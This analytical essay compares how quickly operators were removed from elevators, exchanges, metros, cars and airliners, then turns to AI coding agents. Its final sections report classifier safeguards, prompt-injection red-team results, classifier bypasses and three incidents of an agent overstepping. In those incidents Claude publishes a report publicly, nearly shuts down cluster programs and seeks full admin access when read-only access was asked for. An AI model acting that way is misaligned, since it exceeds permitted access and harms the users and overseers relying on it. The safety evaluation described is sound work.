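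Mullins, whose company had carried out that study, then looked at forecasts of ten years or more about technology, energy, the economy and other subjects. She extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435. After dropping 12 outliers, she again found that early and late errors were equally common. Forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion, and all methods beat uninformed guessing.

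Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five writers of the 1990s, one of them a novelist, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each had come true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles.

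| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Accuracy | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Happened by 2000, in the experts' judgement | Under 50% | Cannot show forecasts that were too late |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Balanced |
| Mullins | 423 | The same | Better than guessing | Balanced |
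| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% | Cannot show forecasts that were too late |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes largely from the scoring rules. Suppose a 1995 forecast said that a robotic scout vehicle would exist by 2020, and one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, because the vehicle existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule the forecast is wrong, because the vehicle came 15 years early and the margin is 7.5 years. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit, and required only a tested prototype in any country. They deliberately ignored how widely armies used a technology, since that depends on wars and politics. Their result is therefore encouraging for forecasts of what machines will be able to do, but it does not cover when people will stop operating them.

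Mullins measures a forecast's error from the date the event happened, so a forecast of an event that never happened has no error in years. If her comparison of early and late errors rests on those measurements, it leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, just as a study of finished textbooks leaves out the teams that gave up. The true balance may lean towards optimism, although nobody has shown by how much.

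Muehlhauser searched for such studies again in 2019 for Open Philanthropy and was sceptical of all of them. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, the facts needed to check them can be hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. A hit rate also means little without knowing how hard the questions were, because it is easy to be right 90% of the time about things that were nearly certain.

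### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions. In 2016, Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the answers in June 2023. The median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others.

The six milestones that came sooner than expected all involved text, speech, code or video, such as transcribing speech or writing simple programs. Those that were overdue included folding laundry and running a telephone banking service as well as a person can. Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found a similar difference, except that here the forecasts about information were too cautious.

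Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and received about 740 replies. By the following June, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

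The nine-out-of-nine result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the only errors Alexander could observe in June 2023 were forecasts that were too late. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could be overdue by then. The better evidence against the 2022 panel is that AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the panel put that milestone in 2027.

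Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. The two surveys were six years apart, and the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between them, although the date for proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals moved up from 2066 to 2037. A forecaster who always answers "in six years" will look accurate once and badly wrong the next time. The researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

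The wording of the question had an even larger effect when the 2016 survey asked about human work as a whole. Researchers gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The answers are 77 years apart, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Perhaps thinking about whole occupations reminds people of the parts of a job besides its main task, which Hinton overlooked with radiologists.

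### Who errs, and in which direction

Reference class forecasting works for tram budgets because planners nearly always err in the same direction. Technology forecasts in general do not seem to lean consistently early or late, so a forecaster has no good reason to move every date ten years in either direction.

The case for correction is stronger for particular kinds of forecast, such as a company's prediction of when its own machines will run without operators in public places. These dates are usually too early. Ford and Lyft gave themselves five years in 2016 and have already taken ten, so doubling the time would not have been enough. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from self-driving cars during a single wave of enthusiasm. Waymo mostly kept its promises about new cities once its service was running, so the correction should be much smaller when a company is repeating something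 it has already done.

People who judge what machines will be able to do by the methods of their own time tend to forecast automation too late. Levy and Murnane made this mistake about driving, and the 2022 panel seems to have made it about language. The error is largest for tasks done entirely in software, where a single new model can reach several milestones at once and be available to users the same day. Forecasts for machines that move through streets and homes have more often been too early. Metro forecasts can be accurate because most of the trains and tunnels for the next ten years are already on order.

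Very little of this evidence is about removing operators. The large studies mostly cover whether a technology exists or an event has happened. The closest exception is TechCast, a forecasting project that estimates when 30% of users in industrial countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti cite its finding that forecasts ten years ahead typically vary by only about one to three years, but the project checked its own work, apparently by asking experts. Even 30% adoption falls well short of the point at which most machines run unattended. In practice, forecasters have only automated driving to learn from when deciding how far to correct a company's date for removing its operators, and nearly all cars that use it still have drivers.

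## Which features of a task carry over from one case to another

To learn from elevators, telephone exchanges, metros, cars and airliners, a forecaster has to work out which of their features affected how long the operators stayed. The table rates the five cases on eight features that may have mattered. A plus means the feature makes it easier to remove the operator, a minus means it makes it harder, and ± means it does some of both. The ratings are for an elevator in an office tower around 1950, an exchange handling local calls in a 1920s city, and metros, cars and airliners as they stood in 2026.

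| Feature | Elevator | Telephone exchange | Metro | Car | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed surroundings | + A shaft behind locked doors | + Wires inside a building | + Its own track, usually with platform doors | − Streets open to everyone | ± Controlled airspace, but all kinds of weather |
| Time to a safe stop | + Seconds | + None, since a failed call just ends | + Under a minute | + Usually under a minute | − Often 20 minutes or more |
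| Rarity and cost of the worst failures | + Rare, with few people in each car | + Rare and seldom deadly | − Very rare, but with hundreds on a train | ± Rare per mile, with few deaths per crash | − Extremely rare, but with hundreds aboard |
| Proof of safety before release | + Engineers can test each brake and lock | + Engineers can place test calls | + Engineers can run empty trains on the real line | − Traffic varies too much and deaths are too rare | − Accidents are too rare to count |
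| One person can supervise many | + Cars need someone only after an alarm | + A few technicians can look after thousands of lines | + One control room can run a line | + About 43 robotaxis per assistant | − Two flights may need help at once |
| Operator's share of cost | + One wage for a handful of riders | + One wage for a few calls at a time | − One wage for hundreds of passengers | + One wage for one or two passengers | − Two wages for 150 passengers or more |
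| Duties besides control | ± Guarding and helping riders | − Billing, enquiries and emergencies | − Doors, faults and evacuations | ± Police, luggage and odd situations | − Diversions, illness and broken equipment |
| Who must give permission | + Mostly the building's owner | ± The company, with regulators approving prices | ± The owner, a safety regulator and often unions | ± Regulators, one state or city at a time | − National regulators, with unions opposed |

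The cost row shows how many customers share an operator's wage. This is only a rough guide to the operator's share of total cost, because it leaves out the cost of the machine itself.

### Stopping and taking over

An elevator with a fault can stop in its shaft and wait for a mechanic, so its automatic controls only have to recognise that something is wrong. The engineering problem is far harder for an airliner because it cannot stop in the air, and its crew or computers have to deal with every fault that arises before it reaches a runway. Whether the machine can stop when a fault occurs probably explains more about the five cases than any other row.

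Bainbridge sorted industrial processes by how fast they go wrong. If the operator can leave a process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening, a manual shutdown is good enough. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

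People are slow to take over because they need to know what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching for alarms lacks that feel when one goes off.

Gottlieb (2018), in *When Robots Take the Wheel*, writes that a pilot may have thousands of feet in which to try several manoeuvres, while a driver in traffic may have a split second and one chance. Gottlieb cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to take control and another in which some needed 17. At 65 mph, a car covers almost a third of a mile in 17 seconds.

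How quickly a vehicle can stop and how much time a person has to take over are easy to confuse, but cars and airliners rank in opposite orders on the two measures. A standby driver is a weak safeguard in a car because there is little time to take over, while an automatic stop is a good one because the car can stop quickly. An airliner cannot stop in flight, but its pilots usually have time to take over, except in the last moments of a landing. This is a good reason to remove the driver altogether once a car can stop safely by itself, and to keep an airliner's pilots even if they seldom touch the controls.

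*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested drivers who were told to supervise a highly reliable automated car on a track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the obstacle while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Drivers did better with a warning in a smaller track experiment, where the car requested a takeover before some roadworks came into view and none of the 17 drivers crashed.

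Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade has held up only in part. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested airline pilots who rely heavily on automation in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely practised, but had got worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A standby operator may therefore still be able to fly by hand but no longer understand the situation well enough to decide where to go.

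Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. The employer then pays a full wage plus extra training for a person who does less and less. If the machine can stop safely, the employer has a strong incentive to skip the standby stage or get through it quickly.

### Interaction and coupling

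The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, one failure leads to another in ways people can foresee, while in a complex system, small failures combine in ways nobody planned for. A tightly coupled system has little slack and no room for delay, so failures spread before anyone can intervene. A loosely coupled system can tolerate delays.

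At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, each of which the staff could easily have handled on its own. The instruments misled the operators, who followed their training and made matters worse. Someone who arrived about two hours later saw what was happening, and without that insight the whole core might have melted. Operators can therefore help cause such accidents and still be the only people able to end them.

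A safe stop is a form of loose coupling, since it gives people time to think. Elevators and telephone exchanges are also fairly linear, so their operators had little to puzzle out. Perrow classes rail transport as tightly coupled but linear, and aircraft as both tightly coupled and complex. He argues that tight coupling requires quick central decisions, while complexity requires people on the spot who can make sense of odd combinations of failures. A cockpit crew provides both, which would be hard for a controller overseeing several flights from the ground.

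Engineers can change both properties. Perrow's example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes kept aircraft apart. Platform doors do something similar for metros. Whether a new machine's surroundings are closed therefore depends partly on money, and a forecaster should find out what it would cost to close them off and who would pay.

Growth can also make a system more complex. A single robotaxi waiting for advice affects few people, but during the San Francisco power cut hundreds of robotaxis depended on the same assistants. Perrow calls such shared dependencies common-mode connections.

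His theory is about accidents, though, and he did not propose it as a guide to staffing. He recommends redesigning or abandoning the most dangerous systems, not adding operators to them. Neither property has a unit of measurement, so two people could place the same machine in different parts of his chart.

### The rule of three

How much failure-free running would prove that a machine is safe? Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

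(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

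Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the fleet would need about 435 million miles instead.

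Showing that the cars are better takes even longer. The last column below gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no failures | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

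Large improvements are easier to detect. By the same formula, cars with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles.

The human fatality rate changes over time. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At the lower rate, a fleet would need 303 million miles. Driverless Future, a blog, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Using the blog's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, this would raise RAND's 275 million miles to about 300 million.

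Waymo, the largest American robotaxi fleet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, taking more than five years of public service to get near RAND's minimum. Its published comparison with human drivers counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not establish the death rate. Waymo also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, because crash rates vary widely by location.

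The rule of three is too strict in one respect, because it leaves out all evidence from before the count began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people base decisions on them. If simulations and injury records counted as b failure-free miles, one simple way to include them would be to change the bound to 3 ÷ (b + n). With b at 100 million, the fleet would need 175 million miles of its own. It would be hard to persuade a sceptical regulator that b is 100 million and not 5 million.

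Elevator engineers could mostly avoid this problem because little unexpected happens in a shaft. They could test a brake thousands of times in a workshop and expect it to behave the same way in service. Driving has too many combinations of events for that. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that when a new safety technology is launched, estimates of its performance rest entirely on tests, and the road record comes later. Waymo removed its drivers under these conditions. An operator can therefore be removed before there is statistical proof that the machine has a low death rate, even though requiring such proof sounds sensible.

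### Which features fit the record

The removal lag was about 17 years for both office elevators and Bell's telephone exchanges. For metros it has passed 40 years and has not ended. Cars have had only six years, too few to show whether they will be faster or slower than those three, and for airliners the lag has not begun. The cases can also be ranked by when the first unattended machine entered service, which was around the 1890s for elevators and exchanges, the early 1980s for metros, and 2020 for cars. No unattended airliner has entered service yet.

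Whether a machine can stop safely fits both rankings, but it only separates airliners from the other cases. It does not explain why operators have been removed more slowly from metros than from elevators. The row for supervision has the same five ratings, so we cannot tell from these cases which of the two features matters. The two are also connected, since one person can look after many machines only if most of them can wait.

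Permission fits the order in which tasks lost their human operators reasonably well. Proof before release matches the order of first service, but cars lost their drivers without it. Ranking tasks by how closed their surroundings are would put airliners ahead of cars, but cars lost their operators first. Ranking them by how bad their worst failures are would put cars ahead of metros, but unattended metros came almost 40 years before driverless cars.

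The money saved by removing an operator is a poor predictor of when the first automated machine appeared, but a better predictor of what happened next. A metro saves little per passenger by removing a driver, while a taxi company saves a wage on every ride. Telephone exchanges and airliners have the same rating for operators' duties besides control, yet most local calls stopped going through operators fairly quickly. These other duties are more useful for predicting how many people will remain, since the telephone operators who stayed were doing them.

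None of the eight rows covers the cost of replacing old equipment, which is a large part of why metros convert so slowly. Adding a ninth row for it would improve the fit to past cases, but choosing a feature because it explains a known exception is a poor way to improve predictions.

Comparisons within one kind of machine are more convincing because more of the other features stay the same. Small and large jets, for example, both need a runway to stop safely. Rutten and colleagues report that Europe has approved some small jets, including the Pilatus PC-24, for one pilot with suitable equipment. They give the number of people aboard as one of the main reasons large aircraft need two, since an airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers. The severity of the worst failure therefore affects crew size, even though that row fits the five cases poorly. But a second pilot's wage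 also costs more per passenger on a flight with six passengers, so cost could explain part of the difference.

### Why almost any story fits

Imagine filling in the table by tossing a coin for each of the 40 ratings, heads for plus and tails for minus. A feature fits the order of removal perfectly if every case with a plus comes before every case with a minus. With five cases in a strict order there are 32 possible rows, and four of them fit in this way (leaving out rows that are all plus or all minus). Each random feature thus has a one in eight chance of fitting. The chance that at least one of eight does so is

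1 − (7/8)⁸ = 66%

People are also good at explaining why a feature has the opposite effect. A costly failure might keep the operator in place, or it might attract money to build a better machine. If either effect counts as a fit, the chance rises to 90%.

Weighting the features does not help, because five machines are too few to determine the weights. Many different sets of weights would match the record exactly but give different forecasts for a sixth machine. For example, the forecast would have a harbour ferry losing its captain early if most of the weight is on being able to stop safely, and late if most of it is on getting permission to run without one.

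Hindsight can also bias the ratings. Metros get a plus for closed surroundings because many now have platform doors, but someone rating them in 1970 would have seen open platforms with crowds at the edge. Ideally, the people who rate the machines would not know when the operators left.

More cases would help a lot. With ten cases in a strict order, the chance that at least one of eight random features fits perfectly in the expected direction would fall from 66% to 7%.

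### Cases that would test the table

The table suggests that lighthouse keepers should have gone quickly, because a lighthouse does not move and has a single owner, and a keeper's wage covers only one lamp. The Swedish engineer Gustaf Dalén won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1912 for regulators that let gas-lit lighthouses and buoys run by themselves, but Britain's last keepers left in 1998. The removal lag was shorter than those 86 years, because it runs to the halfway point rather than the end of the occupation, but removal was still not quick.

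A defender of the table could reply that a lighthouse has no safe stop, because a dark lamp puts ships in danger, and that keepers also ran fog signals and watched for vessels in trouble. These are fair points, but they are much easier to think of after seeing the date.

Trading floors would test more directly whether permission matters, because a computer can match buyers with sellers and a market can halt at once without endangering lives. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched its electronic system, Globex, in 1992 and closed most of its futures pits in 2015, when nearly all futures trading had already moved to screens. In Globex's early years, the exchange belonged to its members, many of whom traded in the pits. If exchanges owned by their traders moved to screens more slowly than others, that would be good evidence that permission matters, since the technology was similar across exchanges.

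Adding mines and ships would help to separate features that go together in the original five cases. A haul truck in a mine can stop as quickly as a car on a street, but it works on private land where the owner decides who may enter. Comparing the two would show how much closed surroundings and permission matter when the machines are similar. A cargo ship, like an airliner, takes a long time to reach safety, but trouble at sea often develops slowly enough for one person ashore to watch several ships. If ships lose their bridge crews early, being able to supervise many machines at once probably matters more than being able to reach safety quickly.

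Perrow's theory also predicts that haul trucks will lose their operators well before ships do, because he describes mining as linear and lists marine transport among the complex, tightly coupled systems. A forecaster could check this by choosing the mines and shipping routes and defining what counts as unattended before looking up when the operators were removed.

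## AI agents and where the transport analogies mislead

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little or no instruction between them. If a programmer tells one to fix a bug, it searches the code, edits some files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. A programmer who watches it work, ready to stop it, is an operator in the same sense as a metro driver, so forecasters draw on the same transport cases. But some of the reasons drivers and pilots were kept have no equivalent in software, and agents can fail in ways that an elevator cannot.

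### How closely people watch agents

The most detailed data come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default requested the user's approval before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. They had gone from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something went wrong, much like the driver of an automatic train.

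The median turn by these agents lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. This resembles a robotaxi calling for remote assistance, except that the person who can help is usually already at the keyboard.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Building owners first let elevators run without operators in easy places, but people seem to supervise agents less on hard tasks, probably because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one. These percentages are rough, since Claude classified the actions and had no record of any later review.

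By the summer of 2026, user approval in Claude Code had become close to a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they did object when they had something substantial to read.

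Anthropic responded by automating the approvals. Since August, most new sessions on its personal and team plans have run in "auto mode". In this mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) blocks any action that looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to requesting approval from a person.

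To compare the two safeguards, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with the agent. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It then tested the classifier on the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
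| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so keeping a person as well as the classifier would have added only 0.6 percentage points. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, as Bainbridge's account of people who watch for rare events would predict.

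The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also sells more when agents run for longer. It found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that nobody had requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The evidence is still fairly strong that approving every step is a poor safeguard, but it does not show that people are useless at reviewing a plan or a finished product.

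Some companies already let agents work unwatched. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. By the standard used for trains and cars, this is unattended operation, with an inspection afterwards.

### What agents can do and what people let them do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

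METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. People often misread the time horizon as how long an agent can work alone. It also compares agents with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an experienced employee.

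METR's time horizon trend has held up well to checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, that is equivalent to little more than four months of progress, which hardly matters to someone forecasting in years. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one, so some of the early growth in horizons took less improvement than it seemed to. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length.

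Freelance work is a tougher test because clients don't design tasks to be easy to evaluate. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next two models it listed.

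A simple formula shows why such a rise can change how people work without removing them. Suppose that a person needs h hours for a project, that checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and that the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the person starts again after a failure, the average human time is

c + (1 − p) × h

Suppose a project takes ten hours to do by hand and an hour to check (both invented figures). If someone checks all the agent's work and redoes the failed projects from scratch, the average time per project is 10.75 hours at a success rate of 2.5% and 6.9 hours at 41.3%. The agent saves time only when its success rate is greater than the checking time divided by the time to do the project by hand, here 10%. In thirteen months, the best agents would have gone from wasting this person's time to saving almost a third of it. But the person still has to check every project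 and do most of them from scratch.

Agents inside AI companies are doing more work on their own, though less than their time horizons suggest. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's data on tasks its researchers delegate. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

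Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon extrapolated from benchmarks to September's best models is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. When the same models are compared, the gap is 33 times. Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible for anybody, which would lower an 80% horizon however good the agents were. Forecasters predicting when people will stop supervising agents should still prefer data from real work at high reliability, because a 50% success rate is too low for people to leave a machine unsupervised.

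People may not let an AI agent work unsupervised even when it is able to. Anthropic's study of autonomy describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more independence than people give them. Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026 instead of jumping whenever a better model came out, which suggests that users gradually came to trust the agent. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments. All three companies sell AI, so they have an interest in persuading customers to use it more.

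The switch to auto mode shows more clearly that permission can change when ability has not. In early August, new users of Claude Code had to approve each action by default. By late August they did not, although the models were the same. People can also remove checks before agents are able to work without them, as probably happened in many of the sessions that started with every check switched off. A forecast therefore needs separate dates for when agents can do a job and when people stop watching them do it.

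### Why agents may lose their operators faster

Software does not need the new trains and platforms that make metro conversions slow. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default and started the change a week later, whereas Paris spent seven years converting a single metro line. By June, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had already written rules letting some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In a separate Anthropic study, the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

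AT&T's slow move to dial telephones is a reason for caution, because the switching equipment was only part of what had to change. A company can install an agent in minutes but may need much longer to decide who approves its work, who fixes its mistakes and which records it may see. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for its large business customers so that their administrators could review it. Still, the delay is likely to be months or a few years, because companies have to change procedures rather than physical infrastructure such as tunnels.

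Unlike an elevator controller, a single AI model can do many jobs, such as writing code, answering customers and reading contracts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

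Horizons in software now double every 3.6 months. At that pace, a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter would be only about two years behind (6.6 doublings). If every field kept that pace, operators in many occupations could lose their role within a few years of each other, which never happened with transport. But the pace may well not hold everywhere. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Use of agents is also concentrated, with nearly half of their actions in Anthropic's sample in software engineering and no more than a few per cent in any other field.

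Most uses of agents also need no licence. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees by changing a setting, much as the owner of an office tower could stop using elevator operators. Waymo needs a regulator's approval to make a similar change. But the data on agents come mostly from programming, which requires no licence, so they are a poor guide to medicine or law, where a licensed person has to answer for the work. Insurers and customers can also insist on a person even when the law doesn't.

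Finally, some outputs need no human reader. If a proof is written in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept the proof, even if nobody watched the agent that wrote it. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, so presumably nobody had run the faulty argument through one.

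A person still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Very few jobs have anything like a proof checker, and software tests catch only the failures someone thought to test for. METR also had models design new evaluations for AI systems, a task that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Operators will probably be removed first from work that a machine can check, both because the check replaces them and because models learn that kind of work fastest.

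### Why agents may keep their operators longer

Waymo can draw its cars' operating domain on a map, but a general-purpose agent has no such boundary. Anthropic's sample included agents that retrieved patients' records, traded cryptocurrency and handled reactive chemicals in laboratories, though some of these may have been simulations. Even one company's agents can be much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A user may not find out that an agent can't do a new task until it has failed.

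The owner can, however, set a boundary with permissions that limit which files, accounts and servers the agent can reach. About 80% of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted access or a requirement for approval. Most actions are also easy to undo, so halting the agent and restoring the earlier version gives something close to a safe stop. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take four that can't be undone.

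Copies of a model also share its errors. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have failed all six runs on only 1 task in 64. A second copy is therefore a weak check on the first, and a hundred copies at a hundred companies may all make the same mistake in the same week. Waymo's cars had a similar problem during San Francisco's power cut, when they all needed help at once.

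Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection, and an attack that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on the others. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, this result is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, or about 4% if the ten attempts at each attack were practically the same test. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model with a comparable safeguard.

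A large advantage of shared software is that a repair reaches every copy, whereas a railway could not retrain all its drivers overnight. After Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Adding a different kind of checker also helps more than adding another copy of the same one, but in the tester experiment people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

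The safety record of one AI model is weaker evidence about the next. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had changed its safeguard, and by November Anthropic was recommending newer versions of all three Claude models. Engineers can gather decades of evidence that an elevator brake works, but an agent's maker may replace the agent before anyone has seen it fail.

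Developers can at least repeat the tests. METR says that about a thousand runs should in principle take a day and that a full evaluation usually takes a week or two, whereas a metro cannot repeat forty years of service that quickly. Waymo also updates its software often, yet researchers reasonably treat its miles as one record. But repeating the tests covers only known kinds of failure, and owners often keep an operator to guard against failures nobody has thought of.

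The largest difference is that an agent may depart from its instructions. A broken elevator usually does less than its passengers wanted, but an agent that meets an obstacle may do something else instead. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices, all of which the classifier stopped. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it was about to shut down programs across roughly two thousand parts of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed other people's work. In the third, it was asked to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to grant full administrative control.

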